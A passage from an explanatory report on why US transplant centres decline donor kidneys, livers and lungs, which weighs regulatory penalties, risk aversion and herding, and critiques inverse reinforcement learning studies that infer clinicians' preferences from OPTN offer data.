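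The 2021 measures raised similar fears. Some centres thought that listing sicker patients would worsen their pre-transplant mortality ratio, although the model predicts more deaths among such patients. The OPTN's committee called this a misperception, but some of its members worried that centres would act on it anyway. In the public comments collected on OPTN's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (2021), the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania raised a different concern, about patients who are hard to match and who may have illnesses that the data do not record. More education would not resolve that concern, because if the model omits those illnesses, the hospital would be right to expect a worse rating.

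A surgeon who declines a kidney out of an exaggerated fear of the regulator is responding to an institutional incentive but is also mistaken about it. Abolishing the measure would probably change the decision, but an accurate explanation of how it works might too. A surgeon who understands the measure perfectly could still decline if its risk model leaves out a risk the surgeon can see, or if one more failure would bring a citation.

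## Risk aversion, beliefs and copying as other causes of declines

Some surgeons would still decline the kidney with a KDPI of 87% even if regulators stopped grading transplant centres. A surgeon might be averse to risk, overestimate the danger to the patient, or take forty earlier refusals as a warning. None of these is an institutional incentive, but each can lead a centre to decline the same kidneys it would decline for fear of a bad report.

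### Attitudes to a bad outcome

Risk aversion is a preference for a surer outcome over a gamble with the same expected value. Suppose someone can have six more years of life for certain, or an even chance of two years or ten. Both options average six years, but a risk-averse person chooses the certain six.

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It is part of prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Whether an outcome is a loss depends on the reference point it is compared with. Suppose a surgeon takes six years as the reference point and counts every lost year twice. An even chance of two years or twelve then scores $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 2 \times 4 = -1$, while a certain six years scores 0, so the surgeon prefers the certain six years even though the gamble averages seven.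 With two years as the reference point, the gamble scores 5 and the certain six years only 4, so the surgeon gambles.

People also tend to feel more responsible for harm they do than for harm they allow, which psychologists call omission bias. A surgeon may therefore feel more responsible for a death on the operating table than for a death on dialysis two years after a refusal, when no one is obviously responsible. Sharif (2022), in *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*, quotes a remark that when a patient dies waiting, doctors "can blame the indifference of the Universe".

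Sharif describes a refusal as the certain option and a transplant as the risky one. For the patient this is doubtful, because staying on dialysis is also risky, as the deaths in the Columbia study showed. A surgeon who was risk averse only about the patient's survival might well accept more kidneys. Refusing is the safe choice mainly for the surgeon, who can't lose a patient in surgery without operating. Risk aversion therefore explains a refusal only when combined with omission bias or with a penalty for deaths after a transplant but not for deaths on dialysis.

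Researchers have measured very little of this directly. Sharif writes that nobody has studied empirically how transplant professionals perceive risk, and that differences between colleagues at the same centre are poorly documented. His own argument rests largely on variation in acceptance rates, which differences in staffing or skill could also produce. Nine years earlier, *Transplantation at the Nexus of Behavioral Economics and Health Care Delivery* (Schnier, Cox and colleagues, 2013) had noted that no one had yet applied behavioural economics to the study of transplant decisions. *The Association Between Risk Aversion of Surgeons and Their Clinical Decision-Making* (Sacks, Dawes and colleagues, 2021) started from the position that the influence of surgeons' risk aversion was unknown even for surgery in general.

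The nearest thing to a measurement of surgeons' loss aversion is a conference abstract, *Behavioral Reference Points in Organ Utilization* (Schnier, Sadiraj and colleagues, 2013). It analysed 2,010,966 kidney offers to 187 high-volume centres between mid-2007 and mid-2010, which led to 29,552 transplants. It treated the median kidney quality as a possible reference point. A loss-averse surgeon should respond more to a small improvement in quality below the median than to the same improvement above it. The study found this pattern in five regions (the OPTN divides the country into eleven). But a surgeon with no loss aversion would also show it if the same drop in quality harms patients more among the poorer kidneys.

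They also tested whether the CMS survival standard worked as a reference point. Missing the standard didn't make surgeons uniformly more cautious. At centres that had missed it, acceptance fell in two regions and rose in five, though these counts include any result with a p-value below 0.10.

In their review article *Potential Impact of Risk and Loss Aversion*, Heilman, Green and colleagues (2017) put more weight on wording. They argued that labelling a kidney "high KDPI" makes the risk seem to jump, although the index is continuous, and that constant talk of sanctions sustains the fear of loss. If they are right, regulators are partly responsible for some of the loss aversion in transplant decisions, and attitudes are harder to separate from incentives than the definitions suggest.

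### A penalty that imitates risk aversion

An incentive can also make a centre behave cautiously even if it has none of these attitudes. For example, a regulator might flag any centre with five or more failed grafts in a year, without adjusting for risk. A risk-neutral centre would care only about the average number of failures and the average harm from being flagged.

If this centre could choose between exactly four failures and an even chance of three or five, it would choose the certain four. Both options average four failures, but the gamble carries a 50% chance of a flag. An observer who didn't know about the flag would call the centre risk averse. The preference reverses when the average is five. Five certain failures would mean a flag, while an even chance of four or six gives the centre a 50% chance of avoiding one, so it would choose the gamble and appear risk seeking.

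The same effect appears in an ordinary year's work. Suppose the centre performs 40 transplants, each with a 5% risk of failure. It expects two failures, and its chance of a flag is

$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{40-k} \approx 0.05$$

If ten of the 40 kidneys carry a 15% risk instead, the centre's expected failures rise by half, to three, but its chance of being flagged nearly quadruples, to about 18%.

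Suppose the centre would give up 20 successful transplants to avoid a flag. With the ten riskier kidneys, it has one more failed graft on average and a further 13% chance of a flag, which it considers as bad as losing about 2.5 transplants. It will therefore behave as though the one extra failure mattered about three and a half times as much as it does to the patients. An inverse method that doesn't account for the flag will put that extra weight into the recovered reward, where it looks like a strong dislike of graft failure.

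Risk adjustment changes the result, and its form matters a good deal. If the regulator flags centres with at least three failures more than expected, the limit for the riskier mix moves from five to six, and the chance of a flag is about 7%. If it flags centres at 2.5 times the expected number, the limit moves to eight and the chance falls below 1%, so the riskier kidneys make the centre less likely to be flagged. (The real CMS test combined a ratio with an excess.) Both results assume that the regulator's model includes the additional risk. If only the surgeon can see it, the expected number stays at two, the limit at five, and the chance goes back to 18%.

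The reversal at the threshold may help explain the odd result in Schnier and colleagues' abstract. A centre that has already missed the standard has less to lose from one more failure, and it can also improve its record by doing more successful transplants. Either could raise acceptance in some regions. The abstract doesn't separate these explanations from each other or from regional differences between centres.

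### What surgeons believe about the risk

Surgeons with the same aims can still disagree about the facts. Sharif describes a study in which 767 surgeons read the same clinical cases, none of which concerned transplants. The share who would operate ranged from 49% to 85% across the cases, and differences in how the surgeons perceived the risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in their decisions.

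Sharif also reports a randomised trial by Sacks and colleagues that tested whether better risk estimates change surgeons' decisions. They gave 395 surgeons case descriptions with the output of a risk calculator and 384 others the case descriptions alone. The calculator made the surgeons' estimates of operative risk more accurate and more alike, but the average willingness to recommend surgery was 3.7 on a five-point scale in both groups. Some surgeons may have become more willing and others less, leaving the average unchanged. Still, the trial gives little basis for assuming that a surgeon with a mistaken forecast would decide differently with a correct one.

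Differences between surgeons at one centre are useful evidence because those surgeons work under the same performance measures. *An Investigation of Surgeon's Effect on Deceased-Donor Kidney Offers and Transplant Outcomes* reports that the identity of the surgeon on call helped predict whether a centre accepted a kidney, although the donor's characteristics mattered more. The surgeon's identity did not predict how the transplant turned out, and the investigators concluded that surgeons' own impressions of quality are uninformative and should not affect the decision. This conclusion goes too far, because outcomes exist only for kidneys that someone accepted. A surgeon who was good at recognising bad kidneys would refuse them, and the kidneys that surgeon accepted might do no better than a colleague's.

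*It's not necessarily science based*, a British interview study of heart and lung offers, found that beliefs and motives were hard to separate in practice. Nine surgeons and ten transplant coordinators talked about the outcomes they expected and whether they could trust the data, but also about working at night, pressures for and against transplanting, and the "microculture" of their teams. These are self-reports, and 19 interviews can't establish how much each factor matters.

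### Learning from other centres' refusals

A surgeon's beliefs about a kidney come partly from other surgeons. A centre that receives an offer for the fortieth candidate on a match run can infer that the earlier candidates' centres declined the kidney.

Suppose half of all kidneys are good and half are poor, and that a centre declines 70% of good kidneys and 95% of poor ones. After one refusal, the odds that the kidney is good fall from 1 to $0.70/0.95 = 0.74$. After three refusals the odds are 0.40, a probability of 29%, and after ten the probability is below 5%. This reasoning is sound as long as each centre decided independently. If later centres copied earlier ones, ten refusals may contain little more information than two or three, and a good kidney can go unused because the first few centres happened to be busy.

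*The Sound of Silence* (Zhang, 2009) looked for this behaviour in the records of a large organ procurement organisation in Texas. The data cover 9,384 decisions about 275 kidneys of blood type A, each of which was eventually accepted. Only 2.9% of the offers were accepted, and the average kidney went to the 34th patient in the queue. After controlling for recorded patient and kidney features, Zhang found that each earlier refusal lowered the odds of acceptance by about 1.4%, so thirty refusals would lower them by about a third.

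Zhang's most striking evidence is weaker than it looks. In 58 cases the data included both kidneys from one donor, and Zhang compared the kidney accepted earlier with the one accepted later. The first went to the 30th patient on average and the second to the 45th. But sorting each pair this way guarantees a gap, even if chance alone decides who accepts. Acceptance positions in the sample had a standard deviation of about 19, and two unrelated draws from a normal distribution with that spread would differ by about 22 places on average, which is more than the 15 places between the matched kidneys.

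The statistical model is more persuasive. Let $\theta$ be the part of a kidney's quality that the records omit. Each patient, with their doctor, receives a private signal $s$ of that quality, such as the doctor's impression. Patient $j$ accepts only if the signal reaches some minimum, $B_j$. For the patient in position $r$, the probability of each possible quality is then proportional to

$$\phi\!\left(\frac{s_r-\theta}{\sigma_s}\right)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\sigma_\theta}\right)\prod_{j<r}\Phi\!\left(\frac{B_j-\theta}{\sigma_s}\right)$$

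where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_\theta$ measure the spread of the signals and of quality. The first term is the patient's own signal and the second is what anyone would expect of a kidney in general. The product contains one factor for each earlier refusal, and each factor shifts weight towards lower quality. A refusal by a very choosy patient (a high $B_j$) shifts it very little. Zhang averages over the possible values of $B_j$, which later patients don't know, and lets patients weigh each offer against the value of waiting for another.

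This model fitted the decisions better than four alternatives. In the most important one, all the doctors can see a defect that the researcher can't, so each refuses the kidney without copying the others. Zhang rejects that explanation, although the test depends on the assumption that quality and signals follow bell curves.

Zhang then simulated 10,000 kidneys to see how patients would fare with different information. The table compares their decisions with the ones they would make if they knew each kidney's true quality.

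| What patients can use | Wrong refusals, as a share of all decisions | Wrong acceptances, as a share of all decisions | Total expected benefit to patients (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own signal | 3.9% | 7.9% | 64.9 |
| Their own signal and earlier refusals | 10.1% | 0.8% | 88.6 |
| Their own signal and everyone's earlier signals | 1.3% | 1.4% | 102.2 |

Learning from earlier refusals more than doubles the number of wrong refusals, but it still leaves patients better off because it protects them from poor kidneys. Patients would do best if centres shared their reasons for refusing. Copying in this market is therefore a reasonable response to poor information, and a system that removed it without supplying better information could do harm.

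A less prominent result in Zhang's paper matters more for inverse reward learning, because it shows that a wrong assumption about what people know can lead to a wrong conclusion about what they want. Zhang's model includes a parameter for patients' attitude to risk. When Zhang assumed that patients learn from refusals, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero, meaning no particular attitude. When Zhang assumed instead that patients see each other's signals, the same decisions made them appear to seek risk, though the estimate was only marginally significant. The estimated weight that patients placed on hidden quality was 0.17 in the first model and 2.26 in the second.

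In *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision*, Doval, Echenique and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in lungs. They studied 32,786 offers from 548 donors in 2019 and 2020, all handled by one large procurement organisation. Centres answered "provisional yes" to more than 95% of offers, after ten minutes on average. Yet for 47% of the donors, every centre on the list eventually refused the lungs.

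With the recorded characteristics held constant, a patient's place on the list had no detectable effect on the provisional answer, but being ten positions further down lowered the odds of final acceptance by about 42%. Doval and colleagues attribute this difference to learning. The provisional answer mostly reflects whether a team is available and the patient is ready. By the time of the final answer, the centre knows the patient's position and can infer that everyone above has refused.

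The contrast between provisional and final answers could also arise if some lungs have faults that surgeons can see but the records omit. Provisional answers cover the whole list, but final answers stop at the first acceptance, so lungs with such faults would tend to be offered further down the list. Final acceptance would then fall with position even if surgeons ignored the earlier refusals, while provisional answers would show no such effect. Zhang tested a similar explanation for kidneys, but comparing provisional and final answers can't rule it out for lungs.

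In Doval and colleagues' simulations, hiding the patient's position raises the share of donors whose lungs find a recipient from 47% to 84%. Only about seven of the 36 additional donors in every hundred have lungs classed as high quality in the model. The average benefit per recipient falls, but the total benefit rises because there are many more recipients. If centres could instead see each other's private assessments, the share would be 49%, close to the present figure. By this account, well-informed centres would also refuse most of the lungs that centres now refuse.

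British data support the same conclusion. In *Herding with Heterogeneous Ability*, De Mel, Munshi and colleagues (2021) found that copying was common among UK transplant centres but thought it added few mistaken refusals, partly because the centres differ so much in their ability to judge an organ. They cautioned that the damage could be substantial in the United States, where the system works differently. In a summary of the same project, *Herding in Quality Assessment*, they estimated that giving every centre a risk index of organ quality would substantially reduce non-use and improve the choice of organs. If so, the main problem is a lack of information, and copying is a symptom of it.

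Copying can also let one centre's incentives affect another's decisions. Suppose the first five centres decline a kidney because each is close to a citation. The sixth is not at risk of one, but it sees five refusals and concludes that the kidney is poor. Its refusal reflects an honest belief, but it would have accepted the kidney if regulators had removed the penalty from the other five. Ng explains the steady rate of non-use after 2007 by proposing that safer centres further down the list took the kidneys, which suggests that centres often did not copy earlier refusals. A method that examines each centre separately would miss the cases where they did.

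### Separating a forecast from the rule applied to it

Adam, Agarwal and Ghassemi (2026), in *Improving Organ Procurement Operations*, tried to measure beliefs and aims separately. They studied a decision that comes before the organ offer, when a hospital refers a dying patient on a ventilator as a possible donor and the OPO must decide whether to approach the family for consent. The data cover 35,856 patients referred to four OPOs between 2016 and 2021. The OPOs approached 11,313 families and obtained authorisation for 7,018 patients, 5,164 of whom became donors of at least one transplanted organ.

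Their model has two parts. The OPO first forecasts $p$, the chance that someone will transplant an organ from this patient if the family agrees, and $\kappa$, the chance that the family agrees. It then weighs benefits against costs. Set the benefit of a successful donor at 1, the cost of approaching a family at $C_a$ and the cost of the later work at $C_p$. An approach is worthwhile if $\kappa(p - C_p) - C_a > 0$, or

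$$p > C_p + \frac{C_a}{\kappa}$$

The forecast is on the left and the decision rule is on the right. Pessimism in the forecast and high costs in the decision rule both lead to fewer approaches, so it is difficult to tell them apart.

Adam and colleagues use additional data to separate the two. They have data on outcomes, so they can estimate the true chance of a transplant and compare it with the forecasts that the OPOs' decisions imply. But they observe outcomes only where an OPO approached the family, and OPOs presumably chose the promising cases, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore use the donor register. Consent is more likely if a patient had signed up, so the OPO lowers its threshold and approaches some families it would otherwise have passed over, but a signature given years earlier at a driving-licence office should be unrelated to the condition of the organs.

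An OPO's decisions still don't show what it believed about a patient's chances or how high a chance it required. Suppose that patients on the borderline of an approach turn out to be suitable donors 41% of the time. An OPO that forecasts 41% for them and requires 41% would approach the same families as one that forecasts 30% and requires 30%. Adam and colleagues choose between these explanations by assuming that OPOs are right, on average, about borderline patients and about the overall transplant rate among authorised donors. This is reasonable, since an OPO sees those results and has reason to care about them, but they acknowledge that if the assumption fails, their model may overstate how accurate the OPOs were. They also assume that OPOs forecast consent correctly, and that costs and rewards are the same for every donor.

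On these assumptions, the OPOs acted as if an approach required at least a 41% chance of a transplant. Their forecasts ranked patients fairly well, placing a random suitable donor above a random unsuitable one 77% of the time, compared with 87% for the best forecast possible from the same information. But they underestimated the chance of a transplant for three-quarters of the patients whose true chance was above 50%. With correct forecasts and unchanged costs, the OPOs would have made 21% more approaches and found 18% more donors.

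Adam and colleagues attribute 12% of the missed donors to mistaken beliefs, 16% to conservative preferences and 72% to families who said no. The 16% is the further gain from approaching every family once the forecasts are correct, so any reluctance to approach a family, however sensible, counts as conservative.

OPO staff know things that the data omit, such as details of a patient's neurological state. The OPOs acted as though this private information had a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6 with the outcome, when the true figure was about 0.05. Staff may have trusted their hunches far too much, but the gap could also reflect a shortage of capacity, because the model treats every unexplained difference between decisions as a response to private information about the organs. If an OPO failed to approach a family because no coordinator was free, the model would attribute the decision to a worthless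 hunch that the OPO trusted heavily.

The decision rule also doesn't reveal what the OPOs value. Adam and colleagues call $C_p$ and $C_a$ "as-if" costs, which can reflect regulation and payment as well as effort. They suggest that OPOs may have set their threshold too high because poor performance had few consequences. Their method separates what an organisation expects from how it acts on that expectation, but it doesn't separate the effects of values and institutional incentives on how it acts.

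### Causes that leave the same refusals

Let $q$ be the chance of a bad outcome if the patient takes a kidney and $w$ the chance of an equally bad one if she waits. A surgeon who weighs the two outcomes equally accepts whenever $q < w$. Four other surgeons differ from this one. The first feels twice as responsible for a death after surgery as for a death on dialysis. The second is loss averse and gives the danger that surgery adds twice the weight of the danger it removes. The third weighs the outcomes equally but believes that kidneys are twice as risky as they are. The fourth has correct beliefs and also weighs the outcomes equally, but works at a centre where each failure brings a penalty that matters to the surgeon as much as the harm itself.

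All four accept only when $2q < w$. If a kidney carries a 20% risk and waiting carries a 30% risk, all four decline it, even though the patient would be better off with it. Their records would match however many offers they received, so an inverse method would return the same reward for each of them.

Some causes produce distinctive patterns of refusals. A threshold penalty makes refusals depend on the centre's recent results, which ordinary risk aversion does not. But a centre close to a threshold has usually just lost several patients, and that may have made its surgeons fearful for reasons unrelated to the regulator. Refusals can distinguish the penalty from this fear only when the centre is beyond the threshold, where the penalty gives it less reason for caution but the fear presumably remains. Copying makes refusals depend on the kidney's place in the match run, but so does a fault that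 every surgeon can see and no database records. Hiding the earlier refusals from surgeons would distinguish these two causes, because it would change their decisions only if they were copying.

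## What has been inferred from recorded transplant decisions

Four machine-learning papers from 2021 and 2022, all co-written by Mihaela van der Schaar of Cambridge, apply inverse methods to the OPTN's liver data, and an economics study applies them to kidney offers in New York. Each of the five produces what looks like a set of preferences. But they don't all study the same choice, and the results depend heavily on which choice the researchers attribute to the expert.

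### Accepting or declining a liver

*Closing the loop in medical decision support by understanding clinical decision-making* (Qin, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) studies 190,525 liver offers with a system called iTransplant. The action is to accept or decline an offer, and 20 criteria describe each offer. Two are versions of the MELD score (Model for End-stage Liver Disease), which rises with a patient's risk of dying within three months. The other 18 describe the donor's age, size, sex, race, liver enzymes, hepatitis status and manner of death, how fatty the liver is, and whether it comes from the local area, the region or further away.

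Qin and colleagues assume that the clinician wants whatever is best now, regardless of later offers, and that the reward for accepting is a weighted sum of the criteria. They point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the version that uses the exponential choice formula, then reduces to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

To see why, take the choice formula for decisions that unfold over time. If the answer doesn't affect what follows, the future part of the long-term value $Q$ is the same number, $k(s)$, for accepting ($a=1$) and declining ($a=0$), and it cancels:

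$$P(\text{accept} \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,1)+k(s)}}{e^{r(s,1)+k(s)} + e^{r(s,0)+k(s)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(s,1)-r(s,0)]}}$$

Only the gap between the two rewards is left, so Qin and colleagues set the reward for declining to zero. Now write the reward for accepting as $\sum_j \rho_j m_j(s)$, where $m_j(s)$ is the offer's score on criterion $j$ and $\rho_j$ is the weight on that criterion. Rearranging gives

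$$\log \frac{P(\text{accept} \mid s)}{1-P(\text{accept} \mid s)} = \sum_j \rho_j m_j(s)$$

which is the equation of logistic regression. The fitting is the same as well, since both methods look for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

The learned reward weight for a criterion is therefore its coefficient in a regression that predicts acceptance. If donor age had a weight of −0.03 per year, a liver from a donor 20 years older would have 45% lower odds of acceptance. An analyst who ran the same regression without using reinforcement learning would get the same number, and would probably call it an association. Calling it a preference requires assuming that the clinician was trying to maximise the weighted sum of the criteria.

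Ordinary logistic regression applies the same weights to every patient, whereas iTransplant uses a neural network to choose weights for each patient and then applies the same equation. Qin and colleagues tested it at ten centres by measuring how often it ranked a random accepted offer above a random declined one. It did so 89.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for logistic regression and 89.9% for a neural network whose workings cannot be read directly. Its exact probabilities need some caution, because they fit the actual decisions less well than those of two older methods. On log-likelihood, which measures this fit and is better when closer to zero, iTransplant scored −0.396, compared with −0.271 for random forests and −0.256 for locally weighted regression.

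At Centre A in the paper, hepatitis, fatty livers and older or heavier donors lowered the odds of acceptance, while a local donor and a high MELD score raised them. Qin and colleagues note that the donor weights match the risk factors in the medical literature. But a centre worried about its survival statistics would avoid the same risk factors, so the match doesn't show that the weights represent the patient's interest.

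The MELD weight is ambiguous for a different reason. A clinician might accept more livers for very sick patients because those patients gain more from a transplant, or because they are unlikely to survive until a better liver arrives, and the regression combines both motives in one weight. Qin and colleagues justify ignoring the future by saying that accepting or declining an offer will not necessarily affect the patient's next one. This is reasonable for a refusal but not for an acceptance, which ends the patient's wait.

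Patient-specific weights revealed a difference that a single set of weights could not show. Centre A was more willing to accept livers from elsewhere in the region for one group of patients than for another. In the first group, 62.1% had liver cancer and a low MELD score, compared with 1.4% in the second. Qin and colleagues explain that patients with this profile tolerate a liver that has spent longer in cold storage.

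They then compared centre A with a centre B that had a similar acceptance rate and a similar number of offers. They trained one model on each centre's decisions and ran both models on A's offers. The models' average predicted probabilities of acceptance differed by only 0.005, but their predictions for a typical single offer differed by 0.11. In one offer, the patient was 38 and extremely ill, with a MELD score of 39, and the donor was 53. A's model gave a 0.72 chance of acceptance and B's gave 0.21. Centre A had accepted the offer. The predictions differed mainly because of the donor's age and the result of a liver enzyme test.

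The strong reluctance captured in B's model may reflect the centre's worse results with older livers, a shortage of staff, or several recent patient deaths that had brought it close to a citation. None of the 20 criteria measures performance or records a centre's workload or recent results. If a centre near a threshold avoids older donors for fear of a citation, that fear will therefore appear as a negative weight on donor age. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions probably depended on factors they had left out, and they suggest adding information on "unit activity and outcomes" in future work.

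### A centre that learns from its results

A centre's policy can also change as it gains experience. In *Inverse Online Learning*, Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022) modelled this for liver offers. They treated each centre as a single decision-maker because of the form of the data. The model uses the state of the liver and the patient, earlier refusals of that liver, and how long the patient survived after the centre's answer.

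A neural network condenses the centre's past offers, answers and outcomes into a set of weights, $\omega_t$, which change over time. Multiplying these by the features of the current offer, $x_t$, gives the perceived benefit of accepting, $\tau_t = \omega_t \cdot x_t$. The chance of acceptance is then

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\tau_t - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the benefit at which the centre is equally likely to accept or decline, and $\alpha$ measures how closely its answers follow the perceived benefit.

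The MELD score had by far the largest weight when it was introduced in 2002, but its weight then fell. Chan and colleagues think clinicians became less willing to rely on a single score. They also found that a centre was less likely to refuse the next offer if the patient had done badly after a refusal than if the patient had done well. The model ranked offers correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a neural network with a fixed policy.

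These results describe beliefs about benefit only if clinicians choose whatever they think will give the patient the best outcome. Chan and colleagues admit that they can't test this assumption, but they consider it very reasonable, because in medicine "a violation would imply malicious intent".

This is too quick. A surgeon who declines a liver to keep a programme open isn't malicious, and may think that closure would harm many more patients. Suppose this surgeon expects livers from older donors to help but declines them because each one adds to the risk of a citation. The model will then report that the surgeon sees little benefit in older livers. It converts an incentive into a pessimistic belief, because the assumption leaves nowhere else to put it. (A reluctance that applied equally to every liver would mostly raise $b$.)

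The model's use of past outcomes makes this worse. Under the 2007 rules, a centre that had just lost several patients could have more to fear from losing another, and so become more cautious. A model that explains every reaction to outcomes as learning would attribute that caution to something the centre had learned about livers, even if the rules caused it.

Chan and colleagues also tried a comparison method that estimated the effect of a transplant on each patient's survival, then assumed the centre chose the option with the better expected result. It ranked offers correctly only 55.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the method's unrealistic causal assumptions. They may be right, because it is hard to estimate a transplant's effect from records when the patients who receive one differ from those who don't. If the estimates were accurate, the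 result would instead be evidence that centres were not simply maximising survival.

The researchers describe their result as one plausible explanation of the clinicians' behaviour and do not claim to have found out what the clinicians were thinking. They warn that people could misuse methods like theirs to attribute the wrong intentions to someone.

### Who received the liver

In the remaining two liver papers, the modelled action is which waiting patient received each liver. No single person decides this, because the official ranking determines who gets the offer and centres then accept or decline it.

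Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, used data on patients registered between 1995 and 2020. (A contextual bandit is a problem in which someone makes a series of separate choices and learns from the result of each.) Whenever a liver arrived, the options were the patients then on the list. The eight features were age, dialysis, life support, blood type mismatch, the difference in weight between donor and patient, and three blood tests: creatinine, INR and bilirubin. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, INR rises when blood clots slowly, and bilirubin is a waste product that a failing liver can't clear. The MELD score combines these three tests:

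$$\text{MELD} = 9.57 \ln(\text{creatinine}) + 11.2 \ln(\text{INR}) + 3.78 \ln(\text{bilirubin}) + \text{constant}$$

Doubling a patient's INR therefore adds 7.8 points, while doubling their bilirubin adds only 2.6.

The method gives each feature a weight that can drift over time, and assumes large jumps are unlikely. In 2000, INR and creatinine were the least important of the eight features. Both became much more important after the MELD score was introduced in 2002, then somewhat less important towards the end of the decade. Hüyük and colleagues link the fall to the growing use of exception points, which move patients up the list for conditions that the blood tests miss, such as liver cancer. Both features became more important again after those points were capped in 2015. The researchers gave the method no information about any of these events.

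This is a good demonstration that the method can detect a change of rules. It is much weaker evidence about clinicians, because the MELD score is part of the official ranking. If $a_j$ is the chance that the centre of the patient in position $j$ accepts, that patient's chance of receiving the liver is

$$P(j \text{ receives it}) = a_j \prod_{i<j} (1-a_i)$$

The allocation rules set the order of the patients, and the centres determine the values of $a$. If there are two patients and each centre accepts half of its offers, the top patient receives the liver with probability 1/2 and the other patient with probability 1/4. Among accepted livers, the top patient is twice as likely to be the recipient, so the method infers a reward gap of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, in that patient's favour. If the order is reversed, the gap becomes −0.69, although neither centre has changed its behaviour.

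The rise of INR could have come entirely from such a change in the order. Hüyük and colleagues present their method partly as a way for policymakers to check whether a new guideline has changed clinical practice. Here, the allocation system applied the new rule whether or not clinicians agreed with it. Chan and colleagues, who studied only the responses to offers, found that the MELD score's weight declined after 2002. The two findings are compatible, because the score can determine who gets an offer even while centres give it less weight in their responses.

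Hüyük and colleagues model a decision-maker who gradually learns about a fixed true reward from the feedback it generates after each choice. In this model, the true reward is what the decision-maker ought to optimise, and their current beliefs about it are what they appear to optimise.

The distinction is useful, but "ought" here means only whatever the feedback rewards. If the feedback to a centre includes a regulator's penalty, avoiding it becomes part of what the centre ought to do. In addition, the version of the method that Hüyük and colleagues ran on the real liver data estimates only the changing beliefs, so the findings about INR concern only what the system appeared to optimise.

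They tested their methods on simulated decision-makers whose true weights they knew, and recovered the changing weights more accurately than standard inverse reinforcement learning did. But the simulated decision-makers chose recipients directly, so the tests didn't cover cases in which a ranking and a series of centres jointly determine the recipient.

Hüyük and colleagues state that their method "does not claim to identify the real intentions of an agent". They also advise users to settle on a hypothesis before running it, because people can explain almost any trend afterwards. They don't follow this advice when they discuss bilirubin. To explain why it gained importance only in 2008, six years after the MELD score was introduced, they suggest that clinicians may have overlooked it until patients became sicker.

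Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, asked how the transplant system trades off need against benefit. Need is based on how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit is the number of days a transplant would add. They estimated both with statistical models. They counted each liver transplant in 2019 as a preference for the recipient over every other patient who could have had that liver. This produced 2,450,718 comparisons from 3,942 livers and 4,070 patients.

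A single reward function gave a weight of 0.0137 to each day of need and 0.0086 to each day of benefit, so one day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit. Hüyük and colleagues then fitted two reward functions in lexicographic order, meaning that the second matters only when the first shows no significant difference between patients. The first function consisted almost entirely of need and the second almost entirely of benefit. A difference in the first function counted as significant only above 0.894, or about 64 days of need ($0.894/0.0139$). They conclude that once the gap in need exceeds 65 days, the needier patient always gets the liver, whatever the difference in benefit.

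"Guarantees" is too strong. In the fitted model, the chance that the needier patient wins on need alone is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.0139\,d - 0.894)}}$$

for a gap of $d$ days, ignoring the tiny weight on benefit. This only just passes one half at 65 days, and at 100 days it is about 62%.

Hüyük and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for why need comes before benefit in the recovered reward. The system first offers a liver on the basis of the MELD score, which measures need, and clinicians may then decline it in the hope of a more beneficial one. On this account, the reward describes the order of steps in the procedure, with the stated policy first and the centres' responses second, and no person has to believe that need comes before benefit. The benefit component is also ambiguous, because longer survival after surgery is good for both the patient and the centre's statistics.

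These four papers are four or five years old. Kang's 2026 lecture note covers newer methods that learn by gradient descent and are meant to avoid some limits of the older ones, such as trouble with large numbers of variables. The newer methods still learn from situations, choices and the situations that follow, with no record of rewards. A better algorithm can take account of a centre's standing with its regulator only if the data include it. The 2026 work on donor referrals by Adam and colleagues is more helpful for understanding motives, since it models an organisation's forecast separately from its decision rule.

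### Declining because waiting is worth more

Unlike iTransplant, the model by Agarwal and colleagues accounts for the fact that accepting an organ ends the wait. It treats the decision on each kidney offer as an optimal stopping problem, in which options arrive one at a time and the chooser must decide when to stop looking.

The data cover 9,623 patients in the New York area between 2010 and 2013. They received 2.7 million offers and accepted 0.14% of them. Kidneys that nobody wanted inflate the number of offers, as they do in the national count. The acceptance rate was 24.5% among the first ten patients offered a kidney, counting only kidneys that met their criteria. Agarwal and colleagues excluded offers that failed for logistical reasons, such as an unavailable surgeon, which should remove some of the refusals caused by limited capacity.

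Let $\Gamma$ be the value of a kidney to a patient, as far as the recorded features and the donor's general quality can predict it, and let $\varepsilon$ be an unpredictable part that follows a standard bell curve. Let $V$ be the value of continuing to wait. The patient accepts if $\Gamma + \varepsilon > V$. The probability of a refusal is therefore $P = \Phi(V - \Gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve, and turning this around gives

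$$\Gamma = V - \Phi^{-1}(P)$$

The records show how often patients refuse each kind of kidney, which gives $P$. The value of waiting comes from the same refusals. An offer can only help a patient who is free to decline it, and its expected gain depends only on $P$:

$$\psi(P) = \phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P)\big) - (1-P)\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve. $V$ is the sum of these expected gains over all the offers the patient can expect, discounted for delay and for the chance of dying or leaving the list first. Agarwal and colleagues know the ranking rules, so they can calculate which future kidneys each patient would be offered.

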